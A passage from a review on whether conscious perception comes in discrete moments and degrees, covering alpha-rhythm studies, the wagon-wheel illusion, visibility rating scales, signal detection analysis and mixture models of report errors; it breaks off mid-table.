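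Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024) replied with a methodological review, *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*, which argues that the experimental designs are ambiguous and that researchers have analysed their data in very different ways. They call for causal tests with methods that leave less to the experimenter's choice. Haarlem and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution*, repeated the 2015 experiment and confirmed only some of its findings. They conclude that the link may be very small and limited to certain stimuli. They found no link with the rate at which a flickering light looks steady. Other groups have found one, but mostly in samples that included patients with a brain disorder that also slows alpha.

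The most useful recent experiment avoids the problem of missed flashes. In *Alpha oscillations and aperiodic neural dynamics jointly predict visual temporal resolution* (Marsicano and colleagues, 2026), 83 people watched two gratings with opposite tilts alternate for about a second. At fast rates the gratings fused into a plaid, and at slower rates people saw them alternate. The threshold between the two averaged about 78 milliseconds and was shorter for people with faster alpha rhythms. Nobody could plausibly miss one of the gratings for a whole second, so this is good evidence that alpha frequency is related to merging itself.

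One result from the same experiment does not fit a steady clock. The threshold was about 86 milliseconds when people had seen a plaid on the previous trial, but 69 when they had seen separate gratings. If frame length alone caused this difference, a 10 Hz rhythm would have to jump to 12.5 Hz depending on the previous answer. More likely, the previous trial changed how people interpreted or classified an ambiguous stimulus.

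Marsicano and colleagues recorded the rhythm only while people rested, so they could not check what it did during the task. This was the main criticism in the public reviews. One reviewer also objected to wording that implied causation, and pointed out that several of the alternation rates lay within the alpha range. The flicker could therefore have driven the brain's rhythm, and performance might partly reflect how well the two matched. Marsicano and colleagues agreed to make it clearer that their findings concern stable differences between people.

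### An illusion that should depend on frame length

The discrete-moment explanation of the flash-lag effect makes a more specific prediction. In this illusion, a flash next to a moving object seems to lag behind it. If the viewer registers only the object's last position in each moment, or frame, the lag should equal the distance the object travels between the flash and the end of the frame, which is half a frame's travel on average. For a rod that turns at 180 degrees a second, the average lag should be 9 degrees with 100-millisecond frames and 7.5 degrees at 12 frames a second.

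Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position*, measured eight such illusions in 61 people, including the flash-lag effect with a rod that turned at this speed. Alpha frequency did not correlate with the size of any of them. The study was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, so it could have missed a weaker one. But the paper also cites two studies in which the sizes of the flash-lag effect and the related Fröhlich effect were almost unrelated across people. If both illusions depended on a common frame length, they should be larger in the same people, whether or not alpha sets that length.

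### What the phase of the rhythm changes

If frames exist, perception should also depend on when a stimulus arrives within the cycle. Johannknecht, Schnitzler and Lange (2024) tested this in *Prestimulus Alpha Phase Modulates Visual Temporal Integration*. They showed 25 people two brief images that each filled about half the positions in a grid. Together the images filled all but one position, and participants had to say which one was empty. Anyone who missed an image could not solve the task, because about half the grid would have looked empty.

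When the interval between images was one over which each person could combine them about half the time, the phase of the rhythm differed between correct and incorrect trials. The phase also predicted the strength of an early brain response to the images. But the researchers found no evidence that the rhythm's frequency set the interval over which people could combine the images. They interpret the results to mean that some phases are better than others for early visual processing.

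The timing of the effect supports this interpretation. The difference in phase appeared 500–800 milliseconds before the images. If a rhythm's frequency varies by 1 Hz, its phase is off by half a cycle after half a second. So a phase measured that early could predict where a frame boundary would fall only if the rhythm were much steadier than recordings suggest.

In *Phase-dependent EEG decoding of continuous visual stimuli*, Deodato and Melcher (2026) showed 22 participants unchanging striped patches for two seconds while they did a task unrelated to the stripes. Using data from the second half of this period, the researchers trained classifiers to tell fine stripes from coarse ones by the pattern of voltages on the scalp. Accuracy rose and fell smoothly over the alpha cycle, by about 1.5% on average. The difference between each person's best and worst phase was about 6% at one electrode,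 though choosing extremes in this way exaggerates any real effect.

Classifiers trained at one phase also worked at the others, and even at the worst phase they did no worse than classifiers trained on random moments. The brain therefore seems to have kept the same representation throughout, though the recordings showed it more clearly at some phases. Deodato and Melcher conclude that this rhythm does not imply frame-like snapshots. They found no such effect for the stripes' orientation, however, and did not ask people what they experienced. Still, a smooth rise and fall in a lasting representation is what one would expect if a rhythm modulated a continuous process.

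### Attempts to change the clock

Correlations cannot show that the rhythm causes anything, so several groups have tried to alter it. In *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015) used an illusion in which one flash with two beeps looks like two flashes. The illusion occurs only when the beeps come within a certain interval of each other, about 100 milliseconds on average. Among 22 people, this interval was longer in those with longer alpha cycles (r = 0.70). In a second experiment, they passed a weak alternating current through the scalp. A current slower than the person's own alpha rhythm lengthened the interval, and a faster one shortened it.

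The hypothesis needs this kind of causal evidence, but the result has another explanation. Samaha and Romei describe a proposal that the first beep makes the visual cortex more excitable one alpha cycle later, so a second beep arriving then can trigger an illusory flash. The interval between beeps that produces the illusion would depend on alpha frequency even if the cortex processed its input continuously.

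Battaglini, Mena and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Alpha tACS on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, applied a 10 Hz current over the right visual cortex. People merged two flashes more often than they did with a sham current, but only on the left, the side this area serves. The location makes a general effect on alertness unlikely. However, the frame hypothesis predicts more merging only for some people, because a 10 Hz current should lengthen the frames of a person whose own rhythm runs at 11 Hz but shorten those of a person at 9 Hz. The extra merging could instead have occurred because stronger alpha activity made the second flash harder to detect.

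Flickering lights or repeated sounds can also drive brain rhythms. *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception* tested the prediction that people would separate flashes better with stimulation at 11.5 Hz than at 8.5 Hz. In the first experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. In the second, alpha rates tended to help slightly more than slower theta rates. The experiments supported a role for phase but gave no clear evidence that changing the frequency changes temporal resolution.

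### A faster rhythm without frames

A correlation between alpha frequency and the ability to separate flashes would follow if the brain took one sample per alpha cycle, but also if the same circuits set both the speed of alpha and the speed at which vision responds to change. A continuous system that responds faster blurs events over a shorter interval, so a person can separate flashes that are closer together. Samaha and Romei note that people with faster alpha also tend to do better on many tasks that don't involve merging events, which suggests a wider difference in processing. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration of bodily signals* (2026) supports the link for combinations of touch and sight, but uses a model that needs no frames, in which alpha frequency matters through the brain's uncertainty about its sensory input.

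Rhythmic sensitivity could produce the correlation as well. Suppose the chance of detecting a flash rises and falls with the alpha cycle around an average p, so that it equals p(1 + m cos φ), where φ is the phase and m the strength of the rhythm. Averaged over all starting phases, the chance of detecting both of two brief flashes d apart is

p²[1 + (m²/2) cos(2πd/T)]

Assume for simplicity that a person reports two flashes whenever she detects both. If detection varies between 50% and 100%, p is 0.75 and m is 1/3. With a cycle of 100 milliseconds, the two accounts then predict these chances of reporting two flashes:

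| Time between onsets | Discrete frames | Rhythmic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 50 ms | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 75 ms | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100 ms | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 150 ms | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When the two flashes start 70 milliseconds apart, as they did with Samaha and Postle's 30-millisecond gap, speeding up the rhythm from 10 to 12 Hz would raise the chance of detecting both from 0.55 to 0.58 without discrete frames, and from 0.70 to 0.84 with them. Both accounts therefore predict the correlation that Samaha and Postle found, but frames predict a larger effect. When the flashes start 40 milliseconds apart, frames still predict an increase, but the other account predicts a decrease because the faster rhythm puts the second flash closer to the opposite phase from the first.

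People get better at separating flashes as the interval between them grows. Rhythmic sensitivity alone does not explain this, but a continuous system with some blur does. A dip in performance at one and a half alpha cycles would count against frames, because the frame account predicts no dip there. A good experiment would use weak flashes and intervals up to about 200 milliseconds, and scale the intervals to each person's alpha cycle.

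Another test is to keep the interval between the two flashes fixed and vary the phase at which they arrive. Frames predict an abrupt change at the phase where the second flash crosses a frame boundary, whereas rhythmic sensitivity predicts a smooth curve. Errors in measuring phase would smooth out an abrupt change too, so a smooth curve is weak evidence against frames, but an abrupt change would be strong evidence for them.

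### Counting alpha cycles

If each cycle is a moment and people judge duration by counting moments, a faster rhythm should make events seem longer. LIDA predicts the same effect when broadcasts are more frequent. Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, compared 55 people's judgments of durations from about 0.1 to 1.2 seconds. People with faster alpha estimated durations more consistently and were generally better at telling which of two was longer, but their estimates were not longer on average.

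This seems to count against a clock made of moments, but the method could have hidden the effect. During practice, people saw the correct answer after misjudging a duration, so someone with a fast clock could have learned to adjust. When people compared two durations, the same clock timed both, so its speed would cancel out. Changing a person's rhythm after practice would be more informative. Morrow and colleagues describe two small experiments of this kind. In one, a current faster than the person's own rhythm made half-second stimuli seem longer, and a slower current made them seem shorter. In the other, which used stimuli of about a second, neither current had any effect.

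### The wagon wheel in steady light

A wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards because the camera records separate frames. If the spokes pass a fixed point r times a second and the camera takes s pictures a second, the wheel advances by r/s of the gap between spokes from one picture to the next. When r/s is three-quarters, the spoke nearest to each old position in the next picture is a quarter of the gap behind it, so the wheel seems to have turned back by that amount. The wheel should therefore seem to reverse when r is between s/2 and s, most clearly near three-quarters of s.

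In 1996 Dale Purves and colleagues reported that people sometimes see the same reversal in steady light, without a camera. VanRullen, Leila Reddy and Koch found in 2005 that the reversal is most common when the pattern repeats about 10 times a second, whatever the distance between spokes. A visual system with a fixed sampling rate would behave this way, and the formula implies a rate of about 13 samples a second, near the top of the alpha range. The group later found that the illusion coincided with changes in brain activity at about that frequency.

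This continuous wagon-wheel illusion was once among the best evidence for frames, because blur alone would not reverse the direction of movement. But people usually have to watch for some time before the reversal appears, and it comes and goes. If the visual system always took 13 samples a second, the reversal should appear at once and persist. In 2004, Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman showed people two identical moving patterns side by side. The patterns often seemed to reverse at different times, which is incompatible with snapshots of the whole visual field.

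Kline and colleagues attributed the illusion to competition between motion detectors. A detector compares the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. In a repeating pattern, it can match one spoke with the next, so detectors for one direction also respond weakly to motion in the other. After long viewing, the response of the detectors for the true direction weakens, and the response of those for the opposite direction is occasionally stronger. This explanation requires no sampling, and the detectors' built-in delay can also explain why the illusion is strongest at a certain rate.

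VanRullen's group replied that attention might sample one object or pattern at a time, since the illusion depends on attention. That would allow two patterns to reverse separately. It would also mean that the sampling is part of how the brain tracks an attended object, so the illusion could not show that a viewer's whole experience comes in frames.

### Could the different time scales be levels of one system?

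An alpha cycle is much shorter than the windows in sequential metacontrast (290–450 milliseconds) and LIDA's cognitive cycle (260–390 milliseconds). LIDA's broadcasts, however, can come every 100–200 milliseconds. If LIDA's episodes follow theta-gamma coupling, one or two alpha cycles would fit into each. These figures need not conflict, because a system can have short steps inside longer ones.

There is some evidence that a slow rhythm can come from a faster one. *Subliminal visual stimulation produces behavioural oscillations in multiple frequencies* (Johannknecht, Schnitzler and Lange, 2025) cites an experiment in which performance fluctuated about eight times a second when people attended to one object, but about four times a second when they attended to several. One explanation is that a single process sampled the objects in turn. This fits VanRullen's later view, that there are several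 sampling rhythms, better than the idea of one frame for all of experience.

The nested account predicts that long integration windows last longer in people with slower alpha rhythms, which researchers could test. If a window always consisted of four alpha cycles, it would last 444 milliseconds in a person with a 9 Hz rhythm and 333 milliseconds in a person with a 12 Hz rhythm. The windows in sequential metacontrast differ between people by about this much. But their length also depends on the task, so the brain would have to use more cycles for harder tasks, and the prediction would hold only among people doing the same task.

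The nested account also has to explain how the fine timing in Herzog's unconscious stage survives. An alpha frame that merged everything within 100 milliseconds would destroy this information before the long window could use it. Alpha could group only some features, or group them after motion detectors had processed the input, but supporters would then have to specify which features. *The Influence of Alpha Frequency on Temporal Binding across the Senses* (2024), a reply to papers about the null result, lists defining the scope of the alpha hypothesis as one of four challenges for future research.

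Even if the levels exist, they cannot all be frames of experience. If a percept becomes conscious only after a 400-millisecond window, the alpha cycles within that window are steps in unconscious processing. If each alpha cycle instead produces a conscious frame, the long window combines contents that are already conscious, and Herzog is wrong that viewers experience nothing of the stimulus until the window closes.

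## What visibility ratings show about degrees of experience

Even if brain rhythms did divide experience into frames, the word "river" could look faint in one frame and vivid in another. The most direct way to find out whether experience comes in degrees is to ask people. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at hundreds of stimuli near the limit of visibility and rates how clearly she saw each one.

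Windey, Vermeiren and colleagues (2014), in *The graded and dichotomous nature of visual awareness*, describe three patterns that researchers use to distinguish graded from all-or-none experience. If experience is graded, the average rating should rise gently as the stimulus gets stronger, many ratings should fall in the middle of the scale, and accuracy should improve with every step up the scale. If experience is all-or-none, the average should rise steeply, ratings should cluster at the two ends, and accuracy should jump from guessing to nearly perfect. The average is the least informative of the three because, like an average brain response, it can result from a mixture of two extremes.

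### Two clusters of ratings during the attentional blink

The best-known evidence for all-or-none experience comes from the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream. According to the review *Visual attention* (2026), they often miss it when it appears 200–600 milliseconds after the first, although they can detect a single target almost perfectly even when each letter in the stream lasts only 10 milliseconds.

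In Sergent and Dehaene's *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), the first target was the string XOOX or OXXO, and viewers had to report its two middle letters. The second target was a word among strings of consonants, and viewers rated its visibility on a 21-position scale labeled only at its ends. They used the scale in an all-or-none way. During the attentional blink, they either identified a word as well as they did outside it or did not detect it at all.

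Dehaene (2026) still used the attentional blink to illustrate ignition in a lecture at the Collège de France. In scalp recordings from a follow-up experiment, the early responses to seen and unseen words were the same. They diverged suddenly at about 270 milliseconds, and Dehaene describes the later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, as all-or-none. But averaging the "seen" and "unseen" trials separately always produces two curves, so the comparison cannot show whether there were intermediate cases.

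The ratings might cluster because viewers habitually move the cursor to one end. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) points out that viewers in the same study used the middle of the scale for words that a mask made hard to see, which is some evidence against this explanation. The result for the blink is less secure, because Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn found intermediate ratings when they repeated the experiment with words.

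### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, replied to Sergent and Dehaene with an experiment that used the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard had developed this scale by showing people brief shapes and letting them make up their own categories. People could have chosen two categories or a hundred. Some began with six but could not keep them apart, and everyone ended up with four. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, define them roughly as follows:

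1. No experience: not even a feeling that something might have appeared.
2. Brief glimpse: a feeling that something was there, but no idea what.
3. Almost clear experience: a blurry experience, with some idea of what the stimulus was.
4. Clear experience: no difficulty seeing the whole stimulus.

In the 2006 experiment, viewers judged the orientation of simple textures shown for different lengths of time. They used all four ratings, and their accuracy differed between ratings. This suggests that the middle ratings reflected real differences in what they had seen.

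The average ratings are much weaker evidence. According to Windey and colleagues, ratings of 3 or 4 became four times more likely with every extra 10 milliseconds of duration. If this means that the odds quadrupled, the share of such ratings would climb from 10% to 90% in about 32 milliseconds. Del Cul and colleagues interpreted a steep rise over 33 milliseconds of extra mask delay as a sudden threshold. Duration and mask delay are different measures, but researchers have used curves of roughly similar steepness to support opposite conclusions.

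Windey and colleagues also describe a brain-scanning study with shapes that appeared for 33–100 milliseconds. Viewers used three categories about equally often, and activity in a network that included parietal and prefrontal cortex varied with the clarity they reported. Ignition should leave that network either active or inactive, so the result seems to count against it but does not rule it out, because the activity was again averaged over many trials.

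The philosopher Matthias Michel raised a more basic objection in 2019, arguing that the scale measures the quality of what people perceive, not how conscious they are of it. For example, someone can be fully aware of a distant figure whose face is a blur. Overgaard and Sandberg reply that this experience is rich in some respects, like the figure's position and the colour of its clothes, and poor in others, like the face. They see no need for a further quantity of awareness. Their reply is reasonable, but Michel's example shows that a low rating is ambiguous. A viewer who reports that "river" looked faint may have had a weak experience of the word or a definite experience of faint letters.

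The categories also combine how clear a stimulus looked with how much the viewer knew about it. A viewer should choose "brief glimpse" only if she has no idea what the stimulus was. She could therefore give this rating when she was fully aware that something had appeared but not at all aware of what it was.

### How the scale shapes the answers

A viewer answering a yes-or-no question must divide her experiences into two groups, even if they vary continuously. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how much her answers depend on where she divides them.

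Suppose a faint word produces an experience whose strength varies from trial to trial around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. When there is no word, random activity in the visual system produces strengths with the same spread around an average of 0. The viewer answers "yes" when the strength exceeds a level called her criterion. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 1 here. Her bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the averages. Researchers can estimate both from the hit rate H (how often she says "yes" when there is a word) and the false alarm rate F (how often she says "yes" when there is none):

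d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. With a neutral criterion at the midpoint, 0.5, she says "yes" on 69% of the trials with a word and 31% of the trials without one. If she is anxious to avoid false claims, she might adopt a more conservative criterion of 1.5. Her sensitivity is still 1, but she says "yes" on only 31% of the trials with a word and 7% of the trials without one. She denies seeing the other 69% of the words, even though on more than half of those trials her experience was strong enough for a "yes" under the neutral criterion.

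A rating scale only adds more criteria. The same experiences can produce any of these answers to the faint word:

| Question | Criteria | Share of answers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.5 | 69%, 31% |
| Four-point rating, criteria far apart | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 31%, 38%, 24%, 7% |
| Four-point rating, criteria close together | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 46%, 4%, 4%, 46% |

The last row looks like all-or-none experience, although the strengths form a single cluster around 1. Sergent and Dehaene's ratings could in principle have arisen this way, but only if their viewers spaced their criteria differently for words in the blink and for masked words.

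Ratings can also make all-or-none experience look graded. A viewer who sees each word fully or not at all may still press the middle buttons because they are there. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) describes an experiment in which people used every point of a rating scale, but their accuracy at classifying words had only two levels, chance for the lowest rating and 90% for both the middle and the highest ratings. Windey and Cleeremans suggest that people thought the experimenter expected them to use the whole scale, or that they chose the middle rating when they had seen some letters but not the word.

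They also found that the 21-point scale increases the share of ratings near its ends, though not enough to split a single cluster into two. Studies that support graded experience have mostly used scales with a few labelled points, while those that support all-or-none experience have mostly used the 21-point scale, so part of the disagreement may come from the scales.

Sandberg and Timmermans compared the Perceptual Awareness Scale with ratings of confidence and with bets on whether an answer was right, and found that ratings on the scale were much more closely related to accuracy. This makes them a better guide to how much information people have, but it does not show how the experience itself varies. The 2021 modelling study found that a model with only continuous variables describes visibility ratings adequately. Since continuous strengths can produce either pattern of ratings, the fit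 shows that a switch is unnecessary to explain them, but a switch could still exist.

### What people miss when they are not attending

The criterion matters most when people do not expect a stimulus. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and most have taken it to mean that people have no awareness of the unexpected object.

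In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) suspected that people see more than they admit. Someone with a vague impression may not report it because they doubt that it counts as "unusual" or worry about seeming not to have concentrated on the task. The researchers ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people in total. In the first three, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial an extra line appeared. In the other two, they counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a display, and an extra shape crossed it. Everyone then said whether they had noticed anything new, and had to guess a feature of the extra object even if they had not.

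| Extra object | Noticed nothing | Sensitivity (d′) of those people | Bias (c) of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | 29% | Location 0.51 | Not measured |
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Red line, 0.2 seconds, with confidence ratings | 31% | Location 0.34 among the highly confident | Not measured |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, location not above chance | 0.85 |
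| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, location not above chance | 0.45 |

To measure bias, Nartker and colleagues showed some people no extra object. In the last experiment, 7% of them said they had noticed one, compared with 71% of those who were shown one. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, which is a clear bias toward answering "no". With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, about 84% of the people shown the object would have reported it, but so would about 16% of the people not shown it. Caution therefore explains a good part of the blindness in this experiment, but probably not all of it.

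The remaining sensitivity is real but often small. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who had noticed nothing picked the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. In the last experiment, the d′ of 0.12 for colour corresponds to only about 52% correct. The fourth experiment's much larger figure for colour is probably an overestimate. People rarely noticed shapes that differed in colour from the squares they were watching, so someone who had seen nothing could sensibly guess that the shape was a different colour from the squares.

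Nartker and colleagues conclude that awareness comes in degrees, but this does not follow from their data. Each person could be surprised only once, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from one "super subject". The group's score of 64% in the first experiment could also arise if 27% of the people who said they noticed nothing knew exactly where the line was and the rest guessed.

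The confidence ratings were meant to show whether only hesitant people had kept some information. The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still performed above chance, but the 601 who were moderately confident did not reliably do so. If confidence reflected only how weak the experience was, the most confident people should have done worst. Some of them may have seen the line clearly and not thought it unusual.

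It is also unclear whether the sensitivity reflects experience. Nartker and colleagues tentatively think it does, because they treat a deliberate judgment about a stimulus as evidence of consciousness unless there is a compelling reason not to. They accept that unconscious processing could produce the same results. Signal detection theory cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because d′ measures how much information guides the answers, whether or not the person experiences the stimulus. In the example of the faint word, a strict criterion hid weak experiences only on the assumption that the viewer was applying her criterion to experiences.

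The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four categories, gives some support to the view that people have weak experiences they don't report. According to Overgaard and Sandberg, people in the original study identified stimuli they rated "no experience" only at chance. When people did the same task with a yes-or-no scale, they were often right about stimuli they said they had not seen. They may have glimpsed many of those stimuli but had no category for a glimpse. But the lowest of four categories will usually contain weaker signals than the lower of two, so accuracy would fall towards chance even if none of those signals were conscious.

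### Gradual colours and sudden words

Windey and Cleeremans noticed that the two camps had used different stimuli as well as different scales. Evidence for graded experience came mainly from experiments with shapes, colours and orientations, and evidence for all-or-none experience from experiments with words and digits. They propose that experience is graded at low levels of processing, where the brain registers simple features, and all-or-none at high levels, where it identifies meanings.

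They reason that colours, unlike words, shade into one another. Someone who sees only part of a red word still sees red, but she must see enough of the letters to recognise the word. This explains why someone might recognise a word suddenly. It is less convincing as an argument that people experience colour by degrees, because on this account the red looks the same however much of it she sees.

Windey and Cleeremans tested the proposal by keeping the stimulus the same and changing the task. When people saw coloured digits and judged either the colour or the number, both accuracy and visibility rose more steeply in the number task. In the experiment with two levels of accuracy, people classified coloured words as animals or objects. When they judged the colour of the words instead, accuracy improved gradually from one rating to the next. The evidence from middle ratings is mixed, because people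 used them more often for the low-level task in one experiment but not in the experiment with coloured words.

These results are good evidence that the task affects how abruptly information becomes available. They are weaker evidence about how a word looks to people, because accuracy measures access to information. People who classified words correctly 90% of the time at both the middle and highest ratings may still have seen the letters less clearly at the middle rating. If so, access to the meaning would have been all-or-none while experience of the letters was graded.

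### One feature at a time

The partial awareness hypothesis, which Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed in 2010, explains middle visibility ratings without assuming that experience of any single feature is graded. It holds that a viewer can become conscious of a word's colour, some of its letters or its meaning independently, and that each of these either enters consciousness or does not.

Suppose each of the five letters in "river" has a 50% chance of becoming conscious on a given trial, independently of the others. The viewer then sees no letters on 3% of trials and all five on another 3%. On the remaining 94% she sees between one and four, and would probably choose a middle rating. Her ratings would look graded even though each letter was either fully conscious or not conscious at all.

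The partial awareness hypothesis suits words, which have obvious parts. Windey and Cleeremans think it fits simpler stimuli less well, and they replace its lowest step, from no experience to single features, with a gradual transition. But the two accounts become hard to distinguish when the parts are small. A patch of colour could become visible one tiny region at a time, and Windey and Cleeremans acknowledge that this could be called either graded or all-or-none. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to specify the parts in advance and ask about each one separately, because a single rating of the whole stimulus cannot show whether the viewer saw all of it dimly or some of it clearly.

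### Scene gist and a demanding second task

Neither account gives attention much of a role. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026) varied it directly in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*. They showed people a greyscale scene for 100 milliseconds with a ring of six letters over it. People first reported whether the ring contained an X or an N, which was easy when the other letters were all Os (low load) and harder when they were a mixture (high load). They then judged whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-point awareness scale.

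In the first experiment, the scenes had eight levels of contrast, from 3% to 24%, and the analysis included 25 people. In the second, the researchers added nine levels of random visual noise, and the analysis included 37. They excluded eight people from the first experiment and five from the second because the curves fitted their answers poorly. The curve, which Sandberg (2011) had also used to compare awareness with accuracy, has four parameters:

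f(x) = a + (b − a)/(1 + e^((c − x)/d))

For ratings in the contrast experiment, x is contrast, a and b are the lowest and highest levels of the ratings, and c is the contrast at which they are halfway between. In this equation, c and d are unrelated to the measures of bias and sensitivity. The larger d is, the more gradual the rise. Ratings go from 10% to 90% of the way up over a range of about 4.4d, so the researchers' estimates of d imply these ranges:

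| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity ratings, contrast | 8 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Clarity ratings, noise | 57 units | 107 units |
| Accuracy, contrast | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Accuracy, noise | 33 units | 49 units (difference not significant) |

Clarity therefore changed more gradually when the letter task was harder, and people also gave more "brief glimpse" ratings. At the highest noise levels, the fitted curves levelled off at about 60% accuracy under low load and 57% under high load (the paper's abstract has this the wrong way round). People whose accuracy fell more under high load also tended to show a larger increase in d (correlation of about 0.39). Kumar and Srinivasan conclude that spare attention helps people suppress visual noise, which makes the change in clarity more abrupt.

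They argue that this is a problem for both accounts. According to the level-of-processing account, the task determines how graded experience is, but the ratings changed even though the scene task stayed the same. The partial awareness hypothesis attributes middle ratings to different features entering consciousness separately, but people always judged the same thing, the gist of the scene.

The objection to the level-of-processing account is fair, though its defenders could add attention as a second influence. The objection to partial awareness is weaker, because a scene has many parts and people rated how clearly they had seen the scene, not its gist. If people became conscious of fewer parts on each trial when the letter task was harder, "brief glimpse" ratings would become more common even if awareness of each part was all-or-none.

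Kumar and Srinivasan say their study is "not a decisive test" between discrete and continuous theories, because an all-or-none process whose threshold varies from trial to trial can also produce a smooth curve. If people see each scene either fully or not at all, and the contrast they need varies across trials with a suitable distribution, the average rating follows the researchers' curve exactly, and d measures how widely the thresholds are spread. A hard letter task that took up most of a person's attention on some trials and less on others would widen the spread and flatten the curve.

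The extra "brief glimpse" ratings are harder to explain in this way, because people who see everything or nothing should not need the middle of the scale. But the harder task could also have made people more reluctant to call a scene "fairly clear", and ratings have no correct answer against which to check for such a change. Other researchers therefore ask people to reproduce a feature, such as a colour, and use mixture models of the errors to estimate how often people missed the feature completely.

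## Telling missed stimuli from blurred ones by the errors people make

In a continuous-report task, the viewer picks the colour she saw from a colour wheel, or turns a striped patch to match the tilt of the one she saw, and the researcher measures how far off she is. Her answer can be slightly or badly wrong, whereas a choice between two options can only be right or wrong.

The usual analysis comes from a 2008 study of visual memory by Zhang and Luck, who treated the errors as a mixture. On some trials the person has information about the colour and answers close to the true value. On the rest she has none and picks at random. If e is the error, as an angle on the wheel, its probability density is

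p(e) = (1 − g)V(e; k) + g/2π, where V(e; k) = exp(k cos e)/(2πI₀(k))

Here g is the share of guesses, which fall evenly around the wheel. V is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, and k is its precision, so a higher k means a narrower curve. I₀(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

All-or-none access predicts that weakening a stimulus raises g and leaves k alone, because the colour gets through less often but just as precisely. Graded experience predicts that k falls. Suppose a clear colour produces 10% guesses and a spread (standard deviation) of 20° on the other trials, which corresponds to a k of about 8.7. The experimenter then weakens the colour:

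| | Guesses | Spread of the other answers | Errors under 30° | Errors over 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear colour | 10% | 20° | 80% | 5% |
| Weakened, all-or-none | 48% | 20° | 53% | 24% |
| Weakened, graded (k about 2.7) | 10% | 40° | 53% | 8% |

The two weakened colours produce the same share of small errors and differ only in their share of large ones, because a blurred impression of purple rarely leads anyone to answer yellow.

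### More guesses, equal precision

In *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception*, Asplund, Fougnie and colleagues (2014) applied this analysis to the attentional blink. In one experiment, 28 people watched a rapid stream of coloured circles that contained two squares. They reported the colour of the second square on a wheel and then said whether the first had been black or white. When the second square came soon after the first, people guessed its colour more often, but when they weren't guessing, their answers were as precise as at longer intervals. The pattern held for other kinds of stimuli and depended on people attending to the first target.

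Tang, Ford and colleagues (2020), in *Neural dynamics of the attentional blink revealed by encoding orientation selectivity*, found much the same with tilted gratings. Guessing rose during the blink, while the width of the error curve did not change. They concluded that people either see the second target fully or guess at random. But their analysis also showed that during the blink, people's answers about the second grating leaned towards the tilt of the first, so some of the apparent guesses were probably not random.

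Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, asked whether attention can bring a stimulus into consciousness after it has gone. A faint grating appeared for 50 milliseconds inside one of two circles, to the left or right of centre. One circle dimmed briefly as a cue to draw attention to that side, either 100 milliseconds before the grating or 100 or 400 milliseconds after it. People then reproduced the grating's tilt. Without a cue, they guessed on about 45% of trials. A cue on the correct side reduced guessing even when it came 400 milliseconds after the grating, though by much less. The cue had no significant effect on precision.

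Thibault and colleagues inferred that the late cue made people see gratings they would otherwise have missed. They argued that if the cue had only preserved the memory of a grating already seen, it would have made the answers more precise. This assumes that fresh memories blur before they disappear. But Zhang and Luck had used the same mixture model in 2009 to argue that colours vanish from memory suddenly, and Pratte (2018) drew the same conclusion about the first second after a display disappears. If they were right, a cue that preserved memories would also reduce guessing without changing precision. So even if the mixture model is correct, a guess may come from a grating the person never saw or from one they saw and forgot.

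### How a weaker signal can look like more guessing

A more general objection concerns how neurons represent a colour or a tilt. Taylor and Bays (2020), in *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates*, simulated a population of neurons that each respond most to one value and less to nearby values. The neurons fire at random moments, and the person's answer is the value that best explains the spikes. In the model, weakening the stimulus only lowers the total activity.

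A simplified version shows what this does to the errors. Suppose each neuron's response curve has a standard deviation of 20°. A single spike from a neuron that prefers purple is then evidence for a colour within about 20° of purple. With several spikes, the best estimate is roughly the average of the neurons' preferred colours, which is more precise. With no spikes, the person can only guess. Halving the average number of spikes repeatedly gives these results:

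| Average number of spikes | Trials with no spikes | Spread of answers on the other trials |
|---|---|---|
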